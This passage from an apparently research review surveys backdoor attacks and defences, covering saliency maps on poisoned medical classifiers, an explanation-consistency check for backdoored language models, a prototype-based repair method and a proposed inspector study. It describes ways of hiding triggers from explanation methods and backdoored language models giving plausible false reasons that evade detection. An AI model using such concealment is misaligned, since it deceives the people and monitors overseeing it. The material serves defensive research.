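Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues came closest to testing the inspector's real situation in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, also from 2022. They trained ordinary networks to rely on artificial marks in the data and checked whether three kinds of post-hoc explanation would reveal this to someone who didn't know which mark to look for. The methods were ineffective, especially for marks with no clear location, such as a blurred background. Saliency maps also sometimes pointed to a mark the network did not use, so an inspector who trusted them would raise false alarms.

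### Saliency maps of poisoned medical classifiers

Results look better when the inspector knows the trigger. In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) planted three triggers in ordinary networks, mainly a ResNet-50, and examined each trigger with three explanation methods. All three triggers worked at a poisoning rate of 10%.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | What the explanations showed |
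|---|---|---|
| Black background of a brain scan changed from 0 to 1 | 100% | A plain gradient map marked the background; Guided Grad-CAM and Input×Gradient did not |
| Slight warp of a brain scan | 96% | No clear separation between the trigger and real features |
| Pen mark beside a skin lesion | 96% | All three methods marked the pen |

Input×Gradient probably failed on the first trigger because it multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. A background pixel with a value of 1 out of 255 gets a score near zero, however much the network depends on it. An attacker who expects this method can hide a trigger in the dark parts of an image.

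On a scan that contained a real tumour and no trigger, the gradient map still showed that the network was somewhat sensitive to the empty background. Nikulins and colleagues interpret this as the network checking for the trigger. If they are right, an inspector could suspect a backdoor without seeing a triggered image, which a PIP-Net's gallery doesn't allow. But they show no map from an unpoisoned network, and gradient maps are often noisy, so a clean network's map might look the same.

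They also tested the maps on 25 images for each trigger by deleting pixels in the order of importance the maps gave them and recording how the network's confidence changed. For the pen marks, they replaced deleted pixels with white. But the network classified a completely white image as malignant with 100% confidence, the same answer the pen mark produces, so this test can't reliably show whether the maps had found the pen. The example images, in which the maps visibly highlight the pen, are better evidence. The study shows which triggers a map can display, but it doesn't measure how often an inspector would notice them, because the researchers knew where to look and report no rate of false alarms.

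### Checking a stated reason by program

A program can read every explanation a busy system produces, which no team of people could do. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, tested this on language models that classify texts and give a short reason for each answer. These reasons are ordinary generated text, and the label doesn't have to depend on them as it does on the rationale in a rationale model. Their defender can query the model but not look inside it, has 256 clean examples, and knows neither the trigger nor the target class.

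Their main check compares the reason with the input. It doesn't ask whether the reason supports the label. The score is

D = 1 − max(share of the reason's content words that occur in the input, similarity of the reason to the closest clause of the input)

Suppose a review says "the plot drags and the jokes fall flat". A clean model might answer "negative", with the reason "plot drags, jokes flat". Every word is in the review, so D is 0. If a trigger forces the answer "positive" and the model gives the reason "heartfelt and uplifting", no word matches and D is close to 1. The defender calculates D for the clean examples and sets a threshold for each predicted label so that about 5% of the clean examples with that label exceed it. A person then reviews any new input whose D is above the threshold for its predicted label.

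Liu and Zou tested 40 combinations of four kinds of attack, five datasets and two language models with 7 billion parameters each. Without the check, the attacks succeeded at least 98.7% of the time. With it, at most 1.9% of triggered inputs both got the attacker's label and escaped review in 37 of the 40 combinations. The three exceptions all involved the Qwen model on news topics, with shares of 5.6%, 9.8% and 50.3%. The check flagged at most 3.7% of clean inputs.

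An alternative is to check whether the stated reasoning supports the label. Liu and Zou adapted an existing method that does this, Chain-of-Scrutiny, but it missed more than 88% of triggered inputs in 36 of the 40 combinations. A backdoored model can apparently give a reason that fits its false label, though in these attacks the reason did not come from the text.

A false-alarm rate of 3.7% is low for an experiment but may be high in practice. If one input in 1,000 carries a trigger and the check catches every trigger, reviewers see about 37 harmless inputs for each attack.

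These attackers trained their models to produce a false label but ignored the reason the models gave for it. Liu and Zou then trained Qwen on news topics to give the false label and a reason that seemed to come from the text. Detection then worked much less well. The table shows the range across the four kinds of attack. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score ranks triggered inputs above clean ones no better than chance.

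| Measure | Main check | With extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.365–0.565 | 0.630–0.670 |
| Attacks missed, reviewing 10% of clean inputs | 69.3–92.4% | 46.2–63.3% |
| Attacks missed, reviewing 20% of clean inputs | 46.1–85.6% | 43.4–50.6% |

In the extra checks, the model quotes its evidence, then classifies the quotes alone, the text without the quotes, and up to five separate pieces of the text. The idea is that a trigger in one sentence may control the label of the whole article while the other pieces still get the right topic. The checks helped, but roughly half the attacks still got through. Liu and Zou note that the checks rely on the compromised model to report its own evidence, and that the evidence it quotes may be the trigger sentence itself.

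Rationale models would have the same limitation from the start, because their rationales consist of words from the input. D would therefore be 0 for every prediction, including those that BadRNL's trigger controls. Classifying the text in pieces might catch such a trigger, since only the piece that contains it should get the false label, but nobody has tried this.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

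A defender may not need to see the trigger. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (Adithya A, Samavedam and colleagues, 2025) repairs ordinary image classifiers using a small set of clean images. Its "prototypes" are averages of a network's internal activations for each class, not pictures for people to look at.

The method assumes that a trigger pushes an image's activations from its true class towards the target class. For each class c, the defender subtracts the average activation for c from the average activation for the target class t to get the direction P_t − P_c. The defender then fine-tunes the network with an extra loss that discourages movement in that direction. To find t, the defender can use Neural Cleanse, the detector that missed a CAT backdoor. A variant treats each class as the target in turn, so the defender doesn't need to know t.

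The table gives some of the results, with the first two rows averaged over four datasets.

| Trigger | ASR before → after | Clean accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 88.7% → 4.8% | 78.3% → 75.2% |
| Blended pattern | 96.1% → 4.9% | 79.4% → 68.9% |
| Sunglasses on a face | 86.2% → 5.0% | 93.3% → 71.7% |
| Tattoo on a face | 72.1% → 2.4% | 78.4% → 86.5% |

The repair removed most of each backdoor's effect, including for triggers that are ordinary objects. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the BadNets patch still worked 18.4% of the time after the repair. The repair also sometimes reduced accuracy. A face-recognition system lost 22 points, which may make it no longer worth using.

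Adithya A and colleagues also tried an attack that makes the activations of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones. Their repair cut the attack's success rate from 98.1% to 0.3% without reducing accuracy on clean images. The attack targets defences that look for a separate cluster of poisoned images, and their repair doesn't rely on finding one. They didn't test an attacker who knows the repair's loss function and tries to train a trigger that reaches the target class by another route.

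The method retrains the model whether or not it has a backdoor, so it produces no false alarms, but the owner never learns whether there was a backdoor. It also works on networks that nobody can interpret. A defender with clean data and access to the weights can therefore get considerable protection without interpretability, and any claim that a readable model is safer should be compared with this protection.

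### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies compares how often people find the same backdoor in a readable model and in an opaque one. A fair test would build a plain classifier, a prototype-based network and a concept bottleneck model on the same encoder, plant the same trigger in some copies of each, and leave the other copies clean. The attack success rates would also have to match across the three model types, because an inspector has fewer chances to notice a trigger that works only half the time.

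The inspectors would not know the trigger, the target class or how many models were poisoned. Some would examine whole models before use, with access to the prototypes, concepts and weights. Others would see single predictions with their explanations, mostly for ordinary inputs. Inspectors given the plain classifier should get saliency maps and the same amount of time as the others, because the real alternative to an interpretable model is an opaque one with the usual tools. Software could be tested the same way.

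False alarms matter as much as backdoors found, as the expert who flagged 59 of 60 lists shows. The test also has to be much larger than that expert's. Each group needs about 90 independent judgements of poisoned models to distinguish a detection rate of 70% from one of 50% by the usual statistical standards, and almost 400 to distinguish 60% from 50%. Those judgements should cover many different triggers, or the result may depend on one conspicuous sticker.

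The choice of attacker would matter most. An ordinary attack that only poisons data would test readable models against careless or limited attackers, where they are most likely to help. The same inspectors should then face an attack that also disguises the explanation, on both the readable models and the saliency maps. Baniecki and Biecek have already built such an attack for PIP-Net, and Noppel and colleagues have built one for saliency maps, so the study mainly still needs inspectors.
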